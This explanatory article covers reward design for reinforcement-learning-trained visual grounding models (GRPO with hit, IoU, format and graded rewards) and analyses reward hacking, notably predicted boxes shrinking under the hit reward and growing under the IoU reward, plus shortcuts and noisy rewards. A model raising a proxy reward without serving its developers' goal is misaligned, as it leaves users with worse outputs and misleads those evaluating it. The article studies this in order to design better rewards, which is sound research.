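# Reward hacking and easy-case bias in visual grounding models trained with reinforcement learning

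## Visual grounding, its rewards and how the training works

Visual grounding is the task of finding the place in an image that a phrase or instruction refers to. A grounding model takes the image and the words and returns a point or a box. Software agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen depend on grounding for every click.

Since 2025, many research groups have trained grounding models by reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, usually comes from a few lines of code that check whether a point falls inside the right rectangle or measure how much two rectangles overlap. Such rewards are exact and take little compute, but training can raise them without making the model any better at finding things, which is called reward hacking. Training can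 also keep improving the model on large, simple targets while small or confusing ones stay about as hard as before, which is called easy-case bias.

### The task in a photograph and on a screen

Given a photograph of a street with several people in it and the phrase "the man in the blue jacket on the left", a visual grounding model should return a box around that man. The box is written as four numbers, for example [112, 80, 236, 410], which give the horizontal and vertical pixel positions of its top left corner and then of its bottom right corner. Researchers call this version of the task referring expression comprehension. The model has to identify the right man, and the photograph may show five. *FORUM* (2026) points out that context, attributes and relations to other objects also define the target.

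On software screenshots, the task is called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding, and the model outputs the place to click. *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a screen showing a music subscription, with the instruction "cancel the subscription" and the answer "Click at [250,433]". A point is enough for a click or tap, but the training data for both photographs and screenshots mark the correct object or interface element with an annotated rectangle, called the target box.

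The models are vision-language models, which read images and text and write their answers as text. They write coordinates digit by digit, like any other text. To score a response, a program extracts the numbers from the finished text and compares them with the target box. Ordinary neural network training relies on derivatives, which cannot be calculated through the extraction step. Reinforcement learning does not need derivatives of the score, because it uses the score only to decide how much to raise or lower the probability the model assigns to each response it writes.

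The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce one annotated answer character by character. This is stricter than necessary for clicks, because any pixel inside the button would do. A reward can give all those pixels the same score. The data already includes the target box, so there is no need to train a second model to judge the answers.

### Three rewards for one predicted box

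Suppose the cancel button in the subscription example has the target box [200, 410, 300, 450]. The box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, with an area of 4,000 square pixels. A model that answers with a box outputs [220, 400, 320, 440]. That box is the right size but sits 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too high.

The hit reward is 1 if the predicted point lies in the target box and 0 otherwise. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the centre of a predicted box as the point. Here the centre is (270, 420), which is inside the button, so the hit reward is 1. The click at (250, 433) would also earn 1.

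The IoU reward uses intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The two boxes overlap from 220 to 300 horizontally and from 410 to 440 vertically:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{80 \times 30}{4000 + 4000 - 2400} = \frac{2400}{5600} \approx 0.43$$

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this value directly as the reward, so the box receives 0.43. Another version gives a reward of 1 when the IoU passes a threshold and 0 when it falls below. With a threshold of 0.5, the same box receives 0. The same prediction can therefore count as a full success, a partial success or a failure, depending on the formula and threshold the developers choose.

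The format reward is 1 when the response follows a prescribed layout, even if it points to the wrong corner of the screen. Shen and colleagues, for example, ask for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, with the box written in a fixed notation. The program needs a rule like this to find the coordinates. Developers usually add the format reward to the geometric reward, sometimes with weights. With a weight of 1 on each, the box above would earn a total of 2 with the hit reward and 1.43 with the IoU reward.

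### One training step with eight attempts

Most of these systems learn with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model, seen as a source of responses with certain probabilities.) A step starts with sampling: the model receives one training example and writes several responses to it, called rollouts. Shen and colleagues take eight, with enough randomness that the rollouts differ. Then the program scores them. With the cancel button as the target and the hit reward as the score, a group might look like this:

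| Rollout | Click | Position | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (250, 433) | inside the box | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | (262, 421) | inside the box | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | (250, 470) | 20 pixels below it | 0 | −0.77 |
| 4 | (214, 446) | inside the box | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | (180, 433) | 20 pixels to its left | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | (330, 428) | 30 pixels to its right | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | (251, 520) | 70 pixels below it | 0 | −0.77 |
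| 8 | (88, 64) | far corner of the screen | 0 | −0.77 |

The last column holds the advantage, which tells the update how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Three hits among eight give a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each hit therefore gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = 1.29, each miss gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77, and the eight advantages add up to zero. Code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives 1.21 and −0.72. Older algorithms such as PPO train an extra model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

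The table also shows that the hit reward does not depend on how far a rollout missed. Rollout 3 missed by 20 pixels and rollout 8 by most of the screen, but both get −0.77.

If all eight clicks had landed in the box, or all eight had missed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. In *GUI-R1*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such groups out of training by having a model answer each candidate example ten times beforehand and discarding the examples it always or never got right.

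The format reward stops affecting the advantages in a similar way once the model has learned the layout, since adding 1 to every reward in a group changes no advantage. It matters when a rollout breaks the format. If rollout 8 had also garbled its tags, the rewards would be 2 for the hits, 1 for the well-formed misses and 0 for rollout 8, and the advantages would be 1.13, −0.38 and −1.89. The strongest training signal in the group would then go toward fixing the layout.

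Next comes the update itself. For each rollout, the algorithm looks at the ratio $s_i$ between the probability that the model gives the response now and the probability it gave at the time of sampling. Training adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

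At the moment of sampling, every ratio is 1. A positive advantage rewards raising the ratio and a negative one rewards lowering it, so the three successful responses become more likely and the five misses less likely. The clip function limits this change. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a hit stops contributing to the update once its probability has grown by 20%, and a miss stops once its probability has shrunk by 20%. This keeps the model from changing too much based on a group of only eight samples. If a ratio moves in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula ensures that the full correction still applies. Clipping only matters when developers make several updates from the same batch of rollouts, because the ratios are still 1 when the algorithm computes the first update.

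The optional last term penalizes the current model $\pi_\theta$ in proportion to how far it has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy from before training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Shen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for referring expressions and to 0 for object detection, where the model has to draw a box around every object of several kinds.

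Training then moves on to the next group, and each update usually uses several groups. The whole procedure can take little compute. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 396 updates in about an hour on eight consumer graphics cards.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to grounding

The training method came from mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason from rule-based rewards, such as whether its final answer to a maths problem matched the known solution. Within weeks, vision researchers noticed that they could check a model's predicted boxes against annotated ones in the same way.

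Shen and colleagues applied it to referring expressions with the IoU reward and a format reward, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model from Alibaba. Lu and colleagues applied the idea to screenshots and deliberately dropped box prediction. They argue that an agent has to perform the right action and doesn't need to outline the button. Their reward checks the type of action (click, scroll and so on), whether the click lies in the target box, and the format. One of their training sets had only 136 examples. Luo and colleagues also used the hit reward for clicks, along with rewards for the action type, the format and any text the agent has to type. A fourth system, InfiGUI-R1, combined hit and IoU rewards, according to Zhou and colleagues.

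The early results looked very good. After reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples, the 3-billion-parameter model of Luo and colleagues scored 25.2% on a hard screenshot test, against 13.8% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, since that model was trained on the data nine times and the supervised one only once. Shen and colleagues gave both methods two passes and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning, especially on questions unlike the training data. Zhou and colleagues were more sceptical about the field as a whole, because these systems differ in base model, data and training procedure all at once, which makes it hard to say how much of a gain came from reinforcement learning itself. Adoption did not slow, and by October 2026 Yuan and colleagues could describe GRPO with a point-in-box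 reward as the standard recipe for grounding models trained with reinforcement learning.

### The test sets

The standard tests for photographs are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. RefCOCO has about 142,000 short expressions for 50,000 objects, many of them with spatial wording such as "on the left". Annotators of RefCOCO+ were discouraged from using such words, so its expressions mostly describe appearance, while those of RefCOCOg are longer and more complex (*Learning Structured Visual Compositional Representations for Weakly Supervised Referring Expression Comprehension*, 2026). The usual measure, also reported in *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), is the share of predictions with an IoU of at least 0.5. Current models have little left to gain on these tests. In a comparison in *ReferFlow* (October 2026), the 2-billion-parameter model WeDetect-Ref scored 94.2% on RefCOCO, 88.1% on RefCOCO+ and 92.1%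 on RefCOCOg. Scores are lower on harder sets such as Ref-Adv, where the target is surrounded by distracting objects of the same category. Qwen3.5-27B scored 66.7% on Ref-Adv, compared with 92.5% on RefCOCO.

In LISA-Grounding, a model must locate objects that it can only identify by reasoning or general knowledge. For example, an expression may refer to a player's role as goalkeeper without describing what the player looks like. Shen and colleagues used LISA-Grounding in 2025 to test whether training on RefCOCO carries over to this task. Reinforcement learning raised their model's score from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 54.8%.

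ScreenSpot contains 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screenshots. ScreenSpot-v2 is the same test with 11.3% of the samples re-annotated to fix wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. *ScreenSpot-Pro*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, is much harder. It uses professional software on high-resolution displays, where the targets are smaller. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), it has 1,581 samples from 23 applications. All of these tests count a click as correct if it lies in the target box, which is the same rule as the hit reward. A model trained on the hit reward is therefore trained on the tests' scoring rule, and its scores cannot reveal faults that the rule does not detect.

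Recent scores come from Yuan and colleagues, *Seg2Click*, *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*, *GroundAnything*, *BiGrounder* and the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, all from September to November 2026. The first row, from 2025, is for comparison.

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-G1-3B (2025) | 90.3 | – | 37.1 | Zhou and colleagues |
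| Seg2Click-9B | 92.1 | 94.1 | 55.2 | *Seg2Click* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | 91.8 | 65.2 | *BiGrounder* |
| Qwen3-VL with SPARK, a search method | 91.1 | 94.3 | 75.9 | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
| GroundAnything | – | 95.6 | 76.0 | *GroundAnything* |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | – | 96.3 | – | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 92.7 | OpenAI |

On ScreenSpot-v2, the models in the table score within five points of each other. On ScreenSpot-Pro, even without the 2025 row, scores run from 55.2% to 92.7%, so the models still differ on small targets. Extra computation when answering helps considerably there. In a collection of published results, *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for a system in which GPT-5.5 examines successively finer crops of the screen. Scores have risen quickly from the 0.8% that Lu and colleagues list for GPT-4o in their table of baselines.

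### Reward hacking, shortcuts and ordinary failure

The developers of a grounding model want a box that fits the object, or a click that does what the user asked. Training maximises a proxy reward, a computed quantity that captures this goal only in part. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or harms it. Shen and colleagues give the example of a maze in which an agent earns 1 point per step and 100 for leaving, so it can collect points forever by walking in circles.

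Reward hacking does not require cunning, because GRPO makes whatever scored well more likely. Under the hit reward, a box two pixels wide in the middle of the cancel button scores 1, and so does a box with the same centre that covers half the screen. If training drifts toward either, the reward does not correct it. Zhou and colleagues observed box sizes drifting under both hit and IoU rewards. Whether this counts as hacking depends on the goal. It is harmless if the software only uses the box's centre as a click, but it ruins the output for anyone who wants to cut the object out of the picture.

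A shortcut is a strategy that works on the training examples for reasons unrelated to the intended skill. For example, if the "close" button is always in the top right corner in the training data, a model can learn to click there whenever the instruction contains "close", without using the screenshot. Someone who checked its training answers one by one would find that they were all correct and deserved their rewards, but the model would fail on a computer that puts the button on the left. With reward hacking in the narrow sense, the same inspection would find bad answers with high rewards. The two problems can overlap, and papers do not always distinguish them, but checking for reward hacking requires a better measure of the answers, while checking for shortcuts requires different images.

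A noisy reward scores some answers wrongly, but unlike in reward hacking, the model gains nothing from the errors. Yuan and colleagues studied a common source of such errors, which is that several elements on a page can do the same thing while only one is marked as the target. On a code-hosting site, for example, a commit's number and its message may open the same page, but the target box covers only one of them. A click on the other does what the user wanted but earns 0. Of their 1,589 training items, 313 had at least one such equivalent element. Changing the reward to accept the equivalents moved average accuracy on four test sets by less than a quarter of a point. On held-out items with several interchangeable copies, every trained model reached the right page every time but picked the annotated copy in fewer than 30% of cases. The models had not learned to exploit the errors, which seem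 to have averaged out. The study used one small model and short training runs, so it does not show that noise is harmless in general. Errors that are all in the same direction, and that a model can learn to predict, make reward hacking possible.

Finally, a model may be unable to do the task. If it clicks the wrong one of forty tiny toolbar icons and earns 0, the reward is correct. Lu and colleagues report that before any of this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B found 20.2% of the text targets and 1.4% of the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro's creative software, so the hit reward cannot have caused those results. After they trained it on 136 examples, it found 27.3% of the text targets and 3.5% of the icons. Accuracy rose by more percentage points on text but by a larger proportion on icons. Accuracy figures like these cannot show whether the training neglected the icons or the icons were harder to learn.

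## How hit and overlap rewards distort box size

The shifts in box size mentioned above come from a small experiment in *GUI-G1* (Zhou et al., NeurIPS 2025). Zhou and colleagues trained the same base model separately with the hit reward and the IoU reward. The predicted boxes shrank under the hit reward and grew under the IoU reward.

### The GUI-G1 experiment

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on 300 random examples from each of three domains (mobile, web and desktop), sampling eight rollouts per example. They left out the KL penalty, an optional term that keeps a model close to its starting point, so nothing in the objective counteracted a gradual change in box size.

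They followed three quantities on ScreenSpot as training went on: accuracy, meaning the share of boxes whose centre lies in the target box, the IoU, and the relative size of the predicted box,

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{box width} + \text{box height}}{\text{image width} + \text{image height}}$$

The cancel button from the earlier example is 100 pixels wide and 40 high. On a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels, a box that fits it exactly has λ = 140/2000 = 0.07.

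| Reward | Accuracy | IoU | Predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | rose | fell later in training | shrank, often to less than the target |
| IoU | fell | rose | grew well beyond the target |

Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking, in opposite directions. They show the results as curves without numerical values and describe no repeated runs, so the size of the effects is unclear. Repeated runs matter in this kind of training because Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the random seed changed ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy by up to 2.6 points. The growth under the IoU reward is easier to trust than the rest because simple geometry predicts it.

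### Why boxes grow under the IoU reward

The effect already appears on a line. Let the target be an interval of width 1, and let the predicted interval have width $b$ and a centre that is off by $d$. As long as each interval sticks out past the other on one side,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{(1+b)/2 - d}{(1+b)/2 + d}$$

Suppose a predicted interval has the correct width, 1, but its centre is off by 0.2. Its IoU is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. Widening it to 1.4 raises the IoU to 1.0/1.4 = 0.71, and narrowing it to 0.6 lowers the IoU to 0.6/1.0 = 0.60. A model that cannot place the centre any better therefore gets a higher IoU by drawing larger boxes.

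The gain stops at $b = 1 + 2d$, where the predicted interval just covers the target. Beyond that, the IoU is $1/b$ and falls as the box grows, so the IoU reward does not favour covering the whole screen. Better centring would also raise the IoU more than enlargement does. Halving the error to 0.1 at the correct width raises it from 0.67 to 0.82. But enlarging requires no new information from the image, and a model can do it for every target at once.

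Real centre errors vary between targets, which weakens the effect. If half are 0.1 and half are 0.3, the best single width is 1.2, which gives an average IoU of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the correct width of 1. But if every target has some error, a slightly oversized box still scores higher on average than one of the correct width.

Enlarging an off-centre box can also raise its IoU in two dimensions. The off-centre prediction for the cancel button, [220, 400, 320, 440], had an IoU of 0.43. Enlarging it around the same centre until it just covers the button gives [200, 390, 340, 450], with an IoU of 4000/8400, or 0.48.

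This does not explain why accuracy fell, since enlarging a box around a fixed centre does not move the click. However, the IoU reward can score a missed click higher than a hit. The box [200, 410, 420, 450] covers the cancel button and another 120 pixels to its right. Its centre is 10 pixels outside the button, but its IoU is 0.45. A small box centred on the button, [230, 420, 270, 440], has an IoU of only 0.20. If both appear in one group, GRPO shifts probability toward the miss. Zhou and colleagues did not check how often this happened, so it is only a possible cause of the lost accuracy.

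### Overlap rewards that leave more room

A thresholded IoU reward is the same for an oversized box as for a tight one, provided both meet the threshold. When a box contains the whole target, its IoU is the target's area divided by the box's area. Such a box can therefore have up to 1.4 times the target's area at a threshold of 0.7, twice the area at 0.5, and 3.3 times at 0.3.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tested all three thresholds on a video task. Their 7-billion-parameter model draws a box on one frame, and a separate segmentation model turns the box into an outline that follows the object through the clip. The threshold of 0.5 gave the best outlines, scoring 53.3. With 0.3, the training reward climbed to about 0.75, but the score was only 26.7, below the 37.9 of the base model without reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking through oversized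 boxes.

That may well be right, but they do not report box sizes, and a low threshold makes a high reward easier to get in any case. The strict threshold of 0.7, which rules out very large boxes, did even worse at 21.0. With this threshold, the reward stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 of 4,000 steps, and 0.20 is what a correctly formatted answer earns under their weights when no box passes. So a bad score after training can come from a reward that is too easy to earn or from one that the model almost never earns, and you need the reward curve to tell which.

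Some rewards place no limit on box size. *MedForge* (2026), a system for detecting manipulated medical images, uses a reward for how much of the forged region the predicted box covers. A box around the whole image would cover all of it. To check for this problem, the developers measured the IoU on 20,000 correctly detected forgeries. The mean was 32% and the median 25%, and they concluded that training had improved localisation and had not led the model to draw huge boxes. Moderately oversized boxes remain possible, though, since a box that contains the entire forged region and has an IoU of 25% has four times the region's area.

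### Why boxes shrink under the hit reward

Unlike the IoU reward, the hit reward doesn't depend on box size when the centre is fixed, so shrinking a box doesn't raise its reward. The drift toward smaller boxes must therefore come from a correlation between size and centring among the sampled boxes. If the smaller boxes happen to be better centred, they receive more reward, and the update makes small boxes more likely along with good centres.

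Imagine a group of eight boxes for the cancel button. Four are 100 pixels wide, and three of them hit. The other four are 200 pixels wide, and one of them hits. With four hits in eight, every hit has an advantage of +1 and every miss −1. Suppose that the update multiplies the probability of each response by $1 + \eta A_i$, which is a simplification of what happens in a neural network. The average width then changes by

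$$\Delta \bar{b} = \eta \cdot \text{Cov}(A, b) = \eta \cdot \frac{3 \times 100 - 100 + 200 - 3 \times 200}{8} = -25\,\eta$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the average width falls from 150 to 147.5 pixels. It would have stayed at 150 if the wide boxes had hit as often as the narrow ones, and it would have risen if they had hit more often.

Zhou and colleagues attribute both drifts to the way GRPO selects among samples. They argue that the hit reward favours smaller boxes because these better capture the core of the target, while the IoU reward favours larger ones because they overlap the target more. The geometry supports their explanation for the IoU reward, but for the hit reward they assume that smaller boxes capture the core better and do not explain why. They illustrate this correlation with example boxes and do not report its strength across rollouts.

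The cause is plausibly geometric. A box entirely inside the target always has its centre inside the target, but a box that extends past the target can miss. If its left edge is correct and its right edge is too far out, its centre falls outside the target once the box is more than twice the target's width. The wide box in the earlier example, which covered the cancel button and 120 pixels beside it, misses this way. A model that sometimes includes a neighbouring label or button would produce many such boxes, and the smaller boxes in its groups would then hit more often.

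This would also fit the timing of the fall in IoU. Better centring raises IoU at first, but the boxes later get so small that it drops again. A perfectly centred box with half the target's width and height has an IoU of 0.25.

The correlation could differ for another model or set of screenshots, and the hit reward might then enlarge boxes or leave their size unchanged. Chance could also contribute, because without a KL penalty or a reward for size, nothing counteracts a random shift in one direction. Recording the width and hit reward of every rollout would resolve most of this uncertainty with little extra work.

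### A corrective reward for the edges

The obvious remedy is to add the two rewards together. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, they found that one of the two could still dominate training. They then added a third reward that compares the edges of the predicted box with those of the target box:

$$R_{\text{Box}} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{a_{\text{left}}} + \dfrac{1}{a_{\text{right}}} + \dfrac{1}{a_{\text{top}}} + \dfrac{1}{a_{\text{bottom}}}}, \qquad a_{\text{left}} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{x}_1 - x_1|}{\text{image width}}$$

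Here $\hat{x}_1$ is the predicted position of the left edge and $x_1$ is the true one. The value $a_{\text{left}}$ is 1 when the two match and falls to 0 when the error is as wide as the screen. The other three edges have values of the same form, and $R_{\text{Box}}$ is the harmonic mean of all four. A harmonic mean is pulled toward the smallest values, so one badly wrong edge lowers the reward more than the same total error spread over all four edges.

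The formula's weakness is that it measures errors relative to the size of the screen. Suppose the target is an icon of 16 by 16 pixels on the 1280 by 720 screenshot, and the model draws a box of the right size 20 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low. The two boxes do not touch, so the hit reward and the IoU are both 0, but $R_{\text{Box}}$ is 0.98. *MedReasoner* (2025), a system for locating structures in medical images, instead divides the distance between corners by the diagonal of the target box, and has a separate reward for matching area and aspect ratio. An error of 20 pixels is nearly 90% of the icon's diagonal but under 20% of the cancel button's.

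Training on $R_{\text{Box}}$ alone failed because the model did not produce answers in the correct format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the reward led training to optimise on uninformative samples, since it gives even badly placed boxes a score above zero. The way GRPO computes advantages makes this plausible. Under the hit reward, a group of eight misses gives no training signal because all eight score the same. Under $R_{\text{Box}}$, the eight rewards almost always differ a little, and dividing by their standard deviation turns differences of a thousandth into advantages as large as those between a hit and a miss. Much of the training would then go into ranking bad boxes. The format failures are still odd, because an answer without a readable box would normally earn no box reward.

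The final model therefore used all three:

$$R = R_{\text{Hit}} + 0.25\, R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\, R_{\text{Box}}$$

For the cancel button, whose target box is [200, 410, 300, 450], the formula gives these values:

| Predicted box | Hit | IoU | R_Box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.375 |
| Right size, off-centre: [220, 400, 320, 440] | 1 | 0.43 | 0.985 | 1.230 |
| Same centre, enlarged: [200, 390, 340, 450] | 1 | 0.48 | 0.985 | 1.242 |
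| Small, in the middle: [230, 420, 270, 440] | 1 | 0.20 | 0.981 | 1.173 |
| Wide, centre outside: [200, 410, 420, 450] | 0 | 0.45 | 0.975 | 0.235 |
| Other side of the screen: [1100, 50, 1200, 90] | 0 | 0.00 | 0.373 | 0.047 |

The hit term corrects the worst fault of the IoU reward, since the small centred box now scores far above the wide one that misses. But enlarging an off-centre box still raises the reward, from 1.230 to 1.242. When the box grows, its left edge goes from 20 pixels off to exactly right, while its right edge goes from 20 pixels off to 40. The total error stays the same, so $R_{\text{Box}}$ falls by only 0.0002.

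Zhou and colleagues report that adding $R_{\text{Box}}$ improved both accuracy and IoU and brought the predicted boxes closer in size to the targets. $R_{\text{Box}}$ may have helped in groups where no box touched the target. The other two rewards are 0 for every rollout in these groups, but $R_{\text{Box}}$ still gives the nearest box the highest score. That would improve centring, and a well-centred box gains less from being too large. A direct penalty on oversized boxes is unlikely to be the reason for the reported improvements.

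This evidence again consists of plotted curves without reported values. The test scores of the finished model, GUI-G1-3B, do not isolate the box reward's contribution, because the model also skipped written reasoning, trained on about 17,000 examples and used a modified GRPO objective.

### Reward hacking, or two incomplete measures

How the box is used determines which of the two changes in box size counts as reward hacking. For an agent that only clicks, the growth under the IoU reward counts, because training raised the reward while the clicks got worse.

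The hit reward fails a user who needs the object's outline, because it rose while the boxes got worse. The larger boxes under the IoU reward are hard to classify. They overlap the targets better, and overlap is the standard measure of a good box, but a user might still prefer a box of the right size that is slightly off-centre. Zhou and colleagues use "reward hacking" loosely, for any model that overfits to one objective and does worse on others, so the term covers all of these cases. Classifying them more strictly would require a single intended goal, and the researchers do not commit to one.

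When a model only needs to click correctly, the hit reward is hard to exploit. Yuan and colleagues executed the clicks of three strong grounding models on two live web applications, a code-hosting site and an online shop. Of the clicks that missed the target box, about one in five on the first site and one in three on the second still had the intended effect. Clicks inside the box failed to have that effect about as rarely as clicks on its exact centre, which failed less than 2% of the time. The reward's errors were therefore mostly good clicks that earned nothing, whereas a model can only exploit bad clicks that earn a reward.

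Direct comparisons also favour the simple hit reward for clicking. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, trained Qwen2.5-VL for 500 steps with several rewards and tested it on ScreenSpot:

| Output | Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 79.9 |
| Box | IoU | 81.6 |
| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the target's centre | 82.7 |
| Point | Hit | 83.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which reinforcement learning was meant to replace, reached 82.6% in the same set-up and outperformed reinforcement learning with either overlap reward. Kang and colleagues conclude that the reward should match what the task requires, a point inside the element. But the comparison changes both the output and the reward, and it has no run that gives the hit reward to a model that draws boxes. The differences are also modest for this kind of training. In a later test, sampling eight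 rollouts per example instead of six lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%, a drop as large as the whole spread in the table.

*GTA1* (2025) reports a larger effect. With the hit reward alone, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 67.7% on OSWorld-G, a test on Linux software. Adding an IoU reward lowered these scores to 42.2%, 89.2% and 59.2%. The random seed is unlikely to explain losses of around eight points on two of the three tests. The losses suggest that learning to outline an element can interfere with learning to click it, even when the total reward still includes the hit reward. In GUI-G1, however, a similar combination helped. *GTA1* did not use $R_{\text{Box}}$, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to say whether that mattered.

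### Points and boxes trained together

Some later systems use the size of the predicted box to decide when to zoom in. Zooming makes small targets easier to hit, but doing it every time takes longer and can cut away useful context. In these systems, the model outputs a click point separately from the box instead of having to click the box's centre, so the box can be too wide on one side without shifting the click.

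Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaZoom-GUI*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in this way with the reward

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{point}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{bbox}}$$

where λ is now a weight between 0 and 1. The point part contains the hit reward and the box part the IoU, each with its own format check. If the predicted box is small, the program enlarges the area around the click and asks the model again. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.6% to 70.6%. On ScreenSpot-v2, where most targets are easy to make out, zooming in every time lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 91.6%, while zooming in only on small predicted boxes gave 94.5%. The predicted sizes were evidently good enough to make that choice.

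*GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with up to two zooms, the first of which happens when the predicted box covers less than 3% of the screenshot. The reward weights the click at 0.6, the IoU at 0.3 and the format at 0.1, and the click part includes a graded term for distance. With these weights, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Moving 0.1 from the click to the IoU gave 45.7%, and moving 0.1 the other way gave 46.1%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the balance does not seem to matter much within this range. Without zooming, the score was 37.0%.

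Errors in box size now affect clicking. If the model draws too large a box around a small target, the program may skip a zoom it needed, and Li and colleagues show an example in which this led to a wrong click. The IoU reward encourages larger boxes, but this would mostly affect targets near the 3% threshold. The cancel button covers 0.4% of the screenshot and the enlarged box around it covers 0.9%, so the program would zoom in either way.

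Li and colleagues also argue that strict IoU-style rewards make a model choose crops that are too tight. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because the IoU reward favours a box slightly larger than the target, which is too loose as an outline but leaves very little context as a crop. A small centring error can then cut off the target. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) uses a reward of this kind, with a weight of 0.30 on the final click and 0.25 on the IoU between each crop and the target box. A crop twice as wide and twice as high as the target has an IoU of at most 0.25, though many people would consider it a sensible view of a small icon.

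Neither Pei and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a run without the IoU term, so it is unknown whether the IoU reward lowers their systems' clicking accuracy as much as it did in *GTA1*. The base models could draw boxes before this training, so a version trained only on clicks might have been able to use the same zoom rule.

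## What graded rewards for click points change

The hit reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild one, so a group of eight misses gives the model no information about which way to move. It also scores a click on the edge of a button the same as one in the centre. From May 2025, several research groups tried graded rewards, which rise as the click gets closer to the target's centre. These give more feedback, but most also give some reward to clicks that miss the target.

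### Distance, Chebyshev and Gaussian rewards

In the formulas below, $h$ is the hit reward. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, added a distance term to it for their model SE-GUI:

$$R = h + \left(1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the click to the target's centre, with horizontal distances divided by the image's width and vertical ones by its height, and $d_{\max}$ is the distance from that centre to the farthest corner of the image. Every hit earns more than 1 and every miss less than 1.

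Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, were more concerned about clicks inside the box. They argue that equal rewards for edge and centre teach a model where an element's boundaries are instead of where its core is. Their reward has grades inside the box and stays at 0 outside:

$$R = h\left(1 + e^{-C m^2}\right), \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{|x - c_x|}{\text{half width}},\ \frac{|y - c_y|}{\text{half height}}\right)$$

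The quantity $m$ is a Chebyshev distance, the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets from the centre $(c_x, c_y)$. It is 0 at the centre and 1 everywhere on the edge, so it fits a rectangular button better than straight-line distance would. The constant $C$ controls how quickly the bonus shrinks.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, dropped the hit reward altogether. Their model outputs a box, and the reward treats the target as a bell curve (a Gaussian) around its centre. The first of two terms depends on how far the predicted centre is from the target's centre, by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$:

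$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\Delta x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma_x = 0.5 \times \text{width}, \quad \sigma_y = 0.5 \times \text{height}$$

Because the curve's width follows the element's size, an error of 20 pixels costs little on a wide button and a lot on a small icon. The second term, coverage, turns the predicted box into a bell curve as well and measures how much the two curves overlap. In each direction, with $\sigma_p$ for the predicted box and $\sigma_t$ for the target, it contributes a factor

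$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_p\sigma_t}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_t^2}}\ \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_t^2)}\right)$$

The square root is 1 when the sizes match. Coverage is the product of the horizontal and vertical factors. The total reward is the sum of the two terms and is at most 2.

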